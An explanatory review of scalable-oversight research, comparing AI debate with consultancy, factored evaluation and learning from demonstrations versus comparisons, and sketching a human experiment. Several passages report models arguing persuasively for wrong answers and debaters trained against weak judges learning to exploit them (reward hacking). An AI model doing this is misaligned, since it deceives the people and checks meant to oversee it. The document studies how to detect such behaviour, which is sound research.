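Irving and Askell built a small game that meets most of the criteria. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They can draw rectangles to indicate parts of the picture and say anything they like about what is inside. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate that can't be a lie.

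In their example, the picture shows a puppy in front of a brick wall. The honest debater marks a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that the head should then continue into a spot where there are only bricks, and the liar says that the ear is poking out from behind them. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks begin, and marks a rectangle that is all one colour. The liar then resigns.

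The judge can't see the picture, so either animal is plausible, and a full argument would have to describe every pixel. As in the debates about prime numbers, the honest player wins by narrowing the disagreement. If a picture has 65,536 pixels and each exchange halves the disputed area, 16 exchanges leave one pixel.

Honest players won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result. A judge can make the game too easy for the honest player by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player reads them off, while the liar has to invent a consistent picture quickly. A computer might do that easily, so we could learn nothing about debates between AI systems from an honest win of this kind. The game is also very different from any question that people would want AI to answer.

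Debates between experts are more realistic and harder to control. The OpenAI researchers tried a few on theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly without making random choices. BPP also allows random choices, as long as the chance of a wrong answer stays small. To hide any signs of lying, the experts wrote the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room sided with the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert did not know what the judge was thinking and never cleared up the mistake.

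In the next debate, the judge asked questions throughout. The experts disagreed about how fast a quantum computer could find out whether a logic circuit has any input that makes it output "true". The liar said a circuit with N inputs would take about N² steps, while the honest expert said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest expert quoted a sentence saying that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, then showed that a step in the liar's algorithm broke this rule. Every judge picked the honest expert, including those who only read the transcript.

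This question has no proven answer, so the answer both experts believed counted as the right one. Tells were also a problem again, because a judge who takes part in a debate can watch the experts' faces. Irving and Askell treated both debates as trial runs and mainly learned that the structure of the debate matters a great deal.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Most of the later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. It suits these experiments because anyone who has read the story can know the answer, some of the wrong options fooled other readers, and the judge can rely on exact quotations. Ought had chosen film and album reviews for similar reasons.

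The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, backed by one to three quotations. Then 194 workers on Mechanical Turk had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, during which they could also look through the story. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had fooled most hurried readers and was the one most careful readers thought most likely to mislead. Workers got 68.0 per cent of these questions right with only the story and 73.3 per cent when they also had the quotations from both sides. When they had the arguments as well, they did no better, getting 71.7 per cent right.

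The two writers had worked separately, so neither responded to the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, replaced the crowd workers with the best 16 of 32 freelance judges, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. After both rounds, these judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for judges who saw only the quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

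*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a much better result on the same set of questions. The judges never saw the story, only the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. The 19 participants, 12 of whom were students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could reply with questions and decided when to end the debate.

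Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The team also developed the consultancy condition several months after the debates had started, when some participants had changed, but adjusting for differences between judges barely changed the result. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The debaters' ratings suggest that some questions had doubtful answers and that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5 per cent.

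This design deals with several of Irving and Askell's criteria. The researchers kept only questions that depended on more than a sentence or two of the story, so one quotation would rarely settle the answer. They let judges ask questions, which prevents the kind of misunderstanding that spoiled the debate about P and BPP. The judge saw the two statements only after both were ready, because liars often took longer to write.

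### Why the results differed

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed. Their debaters always had to expect another round of criticism, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't look at the story.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate these. It also hid the story, but its debates always lasted three rounds and its experts were language models. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions and another model picked the most persuasive one. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the whole transcript was limited to 900 words.

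Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. Debate beat consultancy, its control, whether judges could ask questions or only read the transcript. A good result therefore doesn't require an open-ended debate or a judge who asks questions, so the most likely explanation is that the story was hidden from the judges. When judges can look through the story themselves, an argument helps only if it adds something beyond what they and the quotations already provide.

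The judges' incentives differed too. Parrish and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.15 per question and another $0.40 for a correct answer, so workers lost nothing by being confident and wrong. In their second experiment, they rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure. This cut wrong answers to 13 to 14 per cent of the total, whether or not judges saw the arguments.

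Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and ranked judges on a leaderboard. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Saying 50 per cent at the start scores −1. A judge who is 90 per cent sure, and whose confidence is accurate, can expect about −0.47, and another round is worth its cost if it raises that confidence to about 92 per cent. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so the average judge in a consultancy would have done better to say 50 per cent and leave.

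Selection also makes these judges unusual. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, not on whether the verdicts were right. Ignoring correctness was sensible, because developers who use debate on questions nobody can answer will have to choose judges without an answer key. But the 88 per cent still comes from careful people with practice, as does the 84 per cent, which comes from a group made up mostly of competitive debaters.

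### Liars who give themselves away

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of human experts as debater and consultant, and found no advantage for debate: judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after consultancies. Judges could often tell when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer: they were right in 87 per cent of those consultancies, but in only 74 per cent of those in which it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

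Some judges found they could ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story. Its training had made it fairly honest, so it might reveal the right answer even while defending the wrong one. As with the 15-second trick in the pixel game, the judge wins by exploiting a weakness that a more capable liar wouldn't have.

These results are from 2023, and models have since become far better at arguing. Khan and colleagues had already found that, with language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If this also holds for people, consultancy works unusually well when the consultant is a weak liar, and a comparison that uses such a consultant will understate what debate offers.

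### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have no views about an obscure science-fiction story they have never read, but people do have views on most questions that matter. Irving and Askell worried that debate might strengthen a judge's bias instead of correcting it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They had a language model screen the claims using criteria drawn partly from Irving and Askell's list, then checked the selection by hand. From a pool of 650 people, they chose 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The experts were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Judges answered, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy in which they could ask questions,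 then answered again.

| | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Each protocol had 448 sessions. Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics equally, by about seven points, so there is no sign that it amplified either group's bias. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7). But this is because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

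The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), used 507 participants and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

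Each participant picked a statement, read one debate of three rounds or questioned one consultant, and then picked again. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 in consultancy, it slipped from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The published percentages imply these changes of mind:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
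| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultants changed more minds than debaters did, but they did so almost regardless of the truth. They also raised people's confidence more, by an average of 16 points compared with 10 after debate.

The debate group had more room to improve because more of its members were wrong at the start, but this doesn't explain the result. If half of the group had been right at the start and people had changed their minds at the same rates, 62 per cent would have been right at the end.

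Another reason the 16-point gain is probably too high is that two other conditions produced gains of only 11 and 4 points. The 232 people in those conditions read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others, so up to that point they repeated the main experiment. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. An imbalance that large would be very unlikely by chance, so the combined results are stronger evidence that debate helped than the main condition alone, but the benefit is closer to 10 points.

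Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy. Groups were right 63.0 per cent of the time before talking and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Combining separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3 per cent.

By Irving and Askell's criteria, this task has a serious gap because the participants could check almost nothing. They had agreed not to look anything up, and no software verified the debaters' quotations. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field confirm them. To stop the two debaters from drifting towards the same position in different words, the researchers required each to stick to a general stance, which made the liar's job harder. The debater with the false statement about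 airliners had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, a claim that anyone who remembers Concorde can reject. The rule also prevents the liar from shifting between meanings, the tactic that malicious experts had used to win OpenAI's physics debates.

Judges gained much less in these two studies than in Khan and colleagues' study, where debate raised accuracy by 28 points over guessing. When the story is hidden, judges have a lot to learn from the debate, and verified quotations let them learn it safely. Experiments with model judges are consistent with this. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found debate offered such judges little benefit over answering directly when there was no hidden text.

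### What consultancy leaves out

One table summarizes the main results. For Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, it repeats the figures quoted above, which cover about half of the questions.

| Experiment | What judges could see | Control | Judges | Right in control | Right with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Whole story, 90 seconds | Quotations only | 194 crowd workers | 73.3% | 71.7% |
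| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story, five minutes | Quotations only | 16 selected freelancers | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | 19 people, mostly trained debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | 21 selected annotators | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | Consultancy | 68 people chosen for their beliefs | 60.0% | 70.1% |
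| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | Consultancy | 172 online participants | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate beat consultancy in all four experiments that used consultancy as the control, and lost narrowly in the two that used other controls. The hidden story explains part of this pattern, and the choice of control probably explains some of it too.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, which can reward convincing wrong answers. To make this problem appear, they assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time. This also gives the judge the same starting odds in consultancy as in debate, where one of the two answers is wrong.

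But it makes the consultant much less reliable than most models are. In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent when the consultant argued for the right answer, and fell from 61 to 37 per cent when the consultant argued for the wrong one. The overall figure of 60 per cent is an average of these two results, so it depends on how often the experimenters had the consultant argue for the right answer.

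Suppose instead that the consultant is right in a share q of cases, and that judges respond in the same way as before. Their accuracy would be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This reaches debate's 70 per cent when q is about 0.7, so a consultant who is right more than seven times in ten would have beaten debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where judges resisted false consultants better, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 86 per cent. These figures are rough, because judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would trust it more.

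A model that tries to answer correctly can easily exceed these levels on a reading test. Khan and colleagues gave language models the full story to estimate an upper limit on performance, and the best model scored 92.5 per cent. A person who accepted that model's answers would have been right more often than the human judges of its debates, who reached 88 per cent. Debate is still worth pursuing, because its purpose is to protect people from a model that isn't trying to answer correctly. But a win over consultancy shows only that debate is better than trusting a source that lies half the time, which doesn't establish that it is better than the way people use AI now.

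In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tested a setup closer to how people currently use AI. Non-experts answered difficult exam questions with the help of an ordinary chat assistant, which made mistakes but was not told to mislead them. They did better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. Free conversation with a model is therefore a strong baseline to compare debate against, provided that the model is not deceptive.

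### Fairer comparisons

Another control lets the consultant choose which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Fabien Roger's 2024 proposal of this control, which he called "open consultancy". It measures how much harm a model does when it argues for the answer it would have given anyway. However, a well-behaved model may almost never choose a wrong answer, and then the experiment doesn't test whether the judge can spot one.

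Comparing debate with consultancy also mixes together two advantages of debate. The judge of a debate always hears a case for the right answer, which happens only half the time in consultancy. The judge also sees each side respond to the other. To find out which advantage matters, an experimenter can use double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and one judge reads both.

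*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) made this comparison with a language model as the judge. It also tested ensembled consultancy, in which the judge assesses the two consultants separately and a rule combines the results.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
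| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. The exchange between the debaters added 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones, and hearing both sides accounted for the rest. If human judges are similar, a good part of the gap of nine or ten points in the human studies comes from hearing two cases rather than from rebuttal. None of the four human studies with a consultancy control reports a double consultancy, which would be easy to add.

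The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues comes close to one. Its two writers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. Its control was even stricter, because the control judges saw the same quotations without the arguments. This shows whether people learn from the reasoning or just from the evidence quoted. The same control would suit the hidden-story experiments well, because judges there saw only a small part of each story (3.5 per cent in the average debate run by Michael and colleagues), and nobody knows how well they would have done with those passages alone.

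The conditions should also match in everything except the method. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £16.93 an hour in their main debate condition and £11.48 in consultancy. Their consultancy judges had to think of questions, while debate judges only had to read. Khan and colleagues controlled length more carefully, giving a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150 so that judges saw the same amount of text in both conditions.

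### One judge and one transcript

Nearly all of these experiments test a flat exchange rather than a recursive tree. In a flat exchange, one judge reads everything both experts write and then decides the original question. In OpenAI's physics debates and Ought's factored evaluation, by contrast, experts chose a subclaim for the next round to examine, and judges had to rule on a small piece of the argument without weighing the rest.

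The transcripts in these experiments are short enough for a judge to read in full. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues limited each debate to 600 words. The experts therefore don't have to narrow the dispute as they must in the pixel game. Michael and colleagues recommend that future work continue to use free text and a judge who considers the whole transcript. That is a reasonable way to build something useful soon, but it doesn't test the central claim about task trees, that a judge can reach the right verdict on an argument too large to read.

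The flat experiments do provide some evidence on one part of that claim. Following a single path makes sense only if judges can believe a statement because a capable opponent chose not to attack it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), yet their judges were less accurate. The researchers attribute this to debaters needing less evidence for each claim, because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent does not challenge it.

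That credibility depends on opponents who would have noticed a mistake. In 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to make good use of evidence in the story. These were mostly skilled debaters who had the whole text, which was only about 28,000 characters long. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, which is unsurprising given such short texts and debates. A harder test could use a book or a large computer program, let the experts choose which part to dispute, and show the judge only the last exchange.

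## When each variant is the better choice

None of the human debate studies compared debate with iterated amplification. Ought tested factored generation mainly on exam questions and factored evaluation on reviews, so its results don't show which of the two works better. Until somebody compares the methods directly, the choice depends on the task, the model and the people available. Six conditions matter most:

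| Condition | Supervised variant | Reinforcement-learning variant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sees little of the task can split it well | Essential | Needed only for checking answers | Less important, because experts choose the path |
| Checking is much easier than producing | No special advantage | Strong reason to use it | Strong reason to use it |
| The model can copy closely | Essential | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
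| Experts know the whole tree | Keep them out of the experiment | Necessary for the experiment | Necessary for finding the flaw |
| Training pushes hard for the judge's approval | Safest, if people don't search for whatever impresses them | Most exposed | Exposed, but an opponent can point out tricks |
| One hidden error decides the answer | Random checks will probably miss it | Random checks will probably miss it | Best, if an expert can find it |

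### Can someone who sees little of the task split it well?

The supervised variant depends most on splitting the question well, because the model learns to copy whatever answer the split produces. Suppose a company wants a list of every payment deadline in a 300-page contract. Someone who has never read the contract can ask one assistant per page for its deadlines and then join the lists. Judging whether the contract is fair to the supplier is harder. A generous payment on page 12 may be worthless because of a cancellation clause on page 240, and someone who has read neither page won't know to ask about both.

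In the reinforcement-learning variant, the model can propose that the contract is unfair because page 240 cancels the payment on page 12, so the person only has to ask about those two pages. In a debate, an expert who knows the contract will bring up the clause on page 240.

Language models also depend on good splits. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that handle long texts by passing pieces to further copies of a model. These models often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still affected the final result. Showing them examples of good splits improved both the first split and the final result. So if people can split a task well, even a few demonstrations from them may be valuable.

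Splitting a task can also help when some of the parts remain matters of judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming. The split is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Otherwise, none of the three methods helps much. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes having specialists only rule out wrong answers within their own fields. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem.

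### Is checking easier than producing?

It may take you several minutes to find a word that uses all the letters of "carthorse", but only seconds to check "orchestra". For tasks like this, the reinforcement-learning variant lets the model search for an answer, so the person only has to check it.

Developers often use people's comparisons to train a reward model, then use the reward model to train the model that writes answers. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied why this helps, which is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons. They proved that under ideal conditions, training directly on the comparisons would work just as well.

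In an experiment on summarising online posts, a model trained against a reward model consistently beat a directly trained one by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o. The proposed explanation is that recognising a good summary takes a simpler rule than writing one, and a model can learn a simpler rule from less data.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than producing. They tested this in two ways:

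- They asked for summaries of only two words. The advantage shrank to about one point.
- They scored summaries by how many words matched a particular human summary, in order. The advantage disappeared. To judge by this standard, a model has to know the human summary, and then it could simply write it out.

Both versions learned from preferences, so this doesn't directly test copying, although Swamy and colleagues expect a similar argument to apply. *ReSyn* (2026) comes closer to comparing writing with checking. A language model prepared training material by either solving reasoning problems or writing rules for checking solutions. Models trained with the checking rules improved faster, probably because the rules contained fewer mistakes than the solutions.

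### Can the learner copy closely enough?

An imperfect copy of what a person does may keep the wrong part, as with the robot that stacks blocks. For example, a model that copies a barrister's closing speeches may reproduce the style but get the case wrong. The risk is smaller with customs forms, where a model can copy a clerk almost exactly because each box has one right entry.

Copying can also damage abilities that the model already has. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared training a model to copy answers from a larger, 120-billion-parameter model against training it by reinforcement learning on the verdicts of a 20-billion-parameter checker. Copying made the model worse at mathematics, even though the teacher was much larger than the checker. The suggested cause is that training on new examples can overwrite earlier skills.

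### Are experts who know the tree available?

In a debate, two doctors who know the clinical trials can argue before a layperson about whether a treatment guideline is sound. Nobody can serve as an expert debater on a question such as what a city will look like in fifty years. People can still try factored generation on that question, but the experimenter will have no right answer to score their work against.

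In training, the model takes the expert's place, so it must be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured this with models in every role. Debate beat consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. The gain was largest where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

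An expert who knows the right answer may still be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Before choosing debate, an experimenter should test whether experts can find planted mistakes in arguments of the length they will face.

### How hard will training push for the judge's approval?

Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers a model might give would fool the judge completely. If the judge picks the best of ten answers, there is only a 1 per cent chance that one of them is such an answer. With 5,000 answers, the chance is

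1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

Light training with a reward may therefore work well even with a judge who would be unsafe for heavy training. The supervised variant avoids most of the pressure to get high ratings, unless the people it copies search for the highest-rated answer themselves, a case Christiano describes in his reply to Dai.

Debate gives an opponent a reason to expose tricks, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training against a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

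More rounds may help when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answered, a second criticised the answer and the first replied. A weakened judge, also a model, stayed reliable longest when it saw all three statements. The model trained this way was nearly as accurate as one trained with a stronger judge that saw only the answer and the criticism.

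### Are there many errors or one?

Suppose a person has to choose between two translations of a 300-page manual, one with mistakes on 30 pages and the other with mistakes on six. If they check 50 random pages of each, they can expect to find about five bad pages in the first and one in the second. A debate is less useful here because each expert can show the judge one bad page from the other's translation, and the two will look equally bad.

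If the only mistake is a wrong drug dose on one page, 50 random checks will probably miss it, so debate is the better choice. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect could use both.

### Two signals on the same tree of summaries

Wu and colleagues compared copying and reinforcement learning in their project on summarising novels. An average book had about 200 passages of roughly 450 words each. The model summarised each passage, then combined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, which gave about 20 longer-range summaries per book. Two more rounds of combining usually produced a summary of the whole book.

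Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it had not seen in training. Two labellers read each book, which took over 12 hours on average, and each wrote a summary. They rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Reinforcement learning improved on copying by less in a model with 6 billion parameters than in the largest one, which had 175 billion.

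This comparison favoured reinforcement learning, because the rewarded models had also trained on more human data. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer one with the smaller model, using only passages from the beginnings of books:

| Copying only | Copying, then reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | About equal |
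| 20,000 written summaries | 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | Reinforcement learning clearly better |

The comparisons were also faster to collect. A labeller took about 6.5 minutes to read a passage and write a summary, but 1.8 minutes to make a comparison, partly because labellers made three comparisons for each passage they read. At these speeds, the data in the first row took about 1,083 hours for copying alone and 692 for the mixture, while the data in the second row took 2,167 and 1,383 hours. The mixture therefore achieved the same quality or better in about two-thirds of the time, although a written summary contains far more information than a choice between two summaries.

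These results favour starting with demonstrations and switching to comparisons once more demonstrations stop helping much. They don't show that comparisons would work from the start, because every model trained with rewards had already learned by copying demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning also had side effects. At one point the model developed a strong preference for starting summaries by saying that a character "reflects". Wu and colleagues started each new round of training from the latest copying model rather than from one trained with reinforcement learning.

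### How errors reached the root

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step. A simple calculation shows why this is likely. If every step keeps 90 per cent of the important points, a book that goes through four steps keeps

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of them, even though a labeller who looks at any one step will see good work.

Labellers compared each summary only with the text directly below it in the tree, so they couldn't catch mistakes from further down. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Anyone judging the next summary up would have treated the proposal as fact. Other information, such as small signs of growing resentment spread over many chapters, disappeared because it never seemed important enough to include.

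Errors also made comparisons near the root a noisier training signal, because labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on just the opening passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues never found out why.

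One possible cause is the choice of training tasks. Only about a third were passages from the book, although passages made up most of the tree. But this doesn't fully explain the problem, since the last model did worse at every level.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* suggested letting labellers look up the original text when a summary seemed confusing or contradictory. The paper didn't test this, partly because its models could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read much more, so the idea would be easier to test now. Looking up the text would help with the proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* if the labeller had some reason to doubt the summary.

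### Newer comparisons point in both directions

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) found a very large advantage for copying. A small language model had to diagnose failed AI training jobs and answer in a fixed format. A program scored the answers, with partial credit.

| Training | Average score on the hard questions |
|---|---|
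| None | 30.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5% |
| Copying 1,200 correct answers | 82.8% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 83.0% |

After copying, the model tended to repeat its mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard questions where it still lost marks, three attempts all got the same score. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards better attempts over worse ones, so it can't teach much when every attempt scores the same. The study also favored copying, because the demonstrations were perfect and the reinforcement learning lasted only 60 steps.

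Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied something closer to amplification. They gave a model tasks with long texts and let it write programs that sent pieces of the text to copies of a model. Its average score on eight sets of tasks was 46.1 before training. Reinforcement learning on artificial practice tasks raised the score to 52.9. Training the model to imitate about 9,500 records of successful work, most of them showing how to manage a whole task, raised it to 58.5.

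After training by copying, the model used other copies of itself on 97 per cent of tasks, compared with 43 per cent before training and 45 per cent after reinforcement learning. In a weaker model, reinforcement learning on short tasks reduced the share from 50 to 36 per cent.

Copying scored higher on average, but reinforcement learning beat it on four of the eight sets. Copying's higher average came mainly from some very large wins, such as 82.0 against 60.1 on questions about very long documents. The demonstrations also followed plans from a stronger model that had studied similar tasks, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had to find its own plans. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of a good plan than for copying in general.

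This may explain why Wu and colleagues got a different result. An algorithm had already split up their books, so their model only had to write good summaries, which people can easily compare. The model in the newer study had to learn how to split a task, and it often failed to learn this by trial and error.

A reasonable combination would be to copy people's ways of splitting tasks and use comparisons to improve the answers. Christiano and colleagues thought learning to split a task would generally take much less data than learning to solve it. Ought expected that deployed systems would use both factored generation and factored evaluation.

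### An illustrative experiment with people

A direct comparison would give each method the same questions and the same amount of paid time. As an illustration, suppose that researchers choose 43 reports of about 30,000 words and write one question about each, with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Reading a report takes about two and a half hours. Every verdict gets one hour of paid work:

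| Arm | How the hour is divided |
|---|---|
| Factored generation | 12 people work for five minutes each |
| Factored evaluation | Two experts spend 30 minutes reading and 15 minutes writing in total, and three judges along one path spend five minutes each |
| Debate | Two experts spend 30 minutes reading and 20 minutes writing in total, and one judge spends ten minutes |
| Unaided control | One person has the whole report for an hour |

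The two experts need a combined five hours to read a report, but they take part in ten verdicts on it, so reading takes 30 minutes per verdict. One expert is honest, and the other earns a bonus for every judge who picks the wrong answer. In factored generation, the person at the root writes an answer before seeing the two options, then picks the option closer to that answer. Apart from the experts, nobody works on the same report twice, so factored generation needs 120 people for each report.

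With ten verdicts per question in each of the four arms, the experiment takes 1,720 hours. At the $25 an hour that Ought offered in 2019, wages would total $43,000. Ought's participants together worked about 150 hours a week, and at that rate a group could finish in less than 12 weeks.

The researchers should choose the outcome measures before they start. The main one is the share of correct verdicts. They could also record how confident each judge was, how much of the hour was spent on judging, and whether the honest expert had privately marked the flaw in the other side's case.

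Sagtani and Garg offer a useful example of how to use a pilot. They changed their main question because of the pilot and wrote down the new tests before the full run. They also decided how to describe the results, such as using strong language only for effects of at least five points. They kept one set of questions out of the pilot. In the human experiment, a pilot on other reports could check that people in the control arm are right about 60 per cent of the time. If they score 85 per cent, the questions are too easy.

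### How many judgments it needs

Suppose that the control group is right 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a method that reaches 75 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of independent judgments in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40)]² / 0.15² ≈ 152

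where 0.675 is the average of the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and chance of detection.

But ten judgments on one question aren't independent. If the question is easy or the honest expert is good, most of the ten will be right. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgments on the same question, the number has to grow by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

which gives about 426 judgments, or 43 questions with ten each.

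This may be slightly too many, because all four arms use the same questions. Comparing the arms question by question removes much of the effect of questions that are hard in every arm, but not the effect of a weak honest expert, who harms only one arm.

Asking more questions with fewer judgments on each would reduce the total number of judgments needed. With three per question, 213 judgments across 71 questions would be enough. This would halve the time the control arm takes, but the debate arm would take about 460 hours instead of 430 because experts would have to read 28 more reports.

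### The decision rule

The researchers also need to decide in advance what they will conclude. One possible rule is:

1. Compare debate with the control first, then factored evaluation, then factored generation. Stop at the first method whose 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain isn't entirely above zero, and treat any later comparisons as exploratory.
2. Call a gain of less than five points small, even if it is statistically significant.
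3. If several methods pass, choose the most accurate. If the best two are within five points of each other, choose the one that takes less of the judges' time.

Testing in a fixed order keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent without a larger sample. The third step needs the five-point margin because the experiment can't reliably separate two good methods. Distinguishing 75 per cent from 70 would take about 1,250 independent judgments in each arm, or 3,500 if the judgments had the same correlation.

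Factored evaluation and debate face a harder test than the other two arms because someone is trying to mislead the judges. Factored generation has no such adversary, which may explain a narrow win. If it loses, the reason may be that an hour allows only 12 turns.

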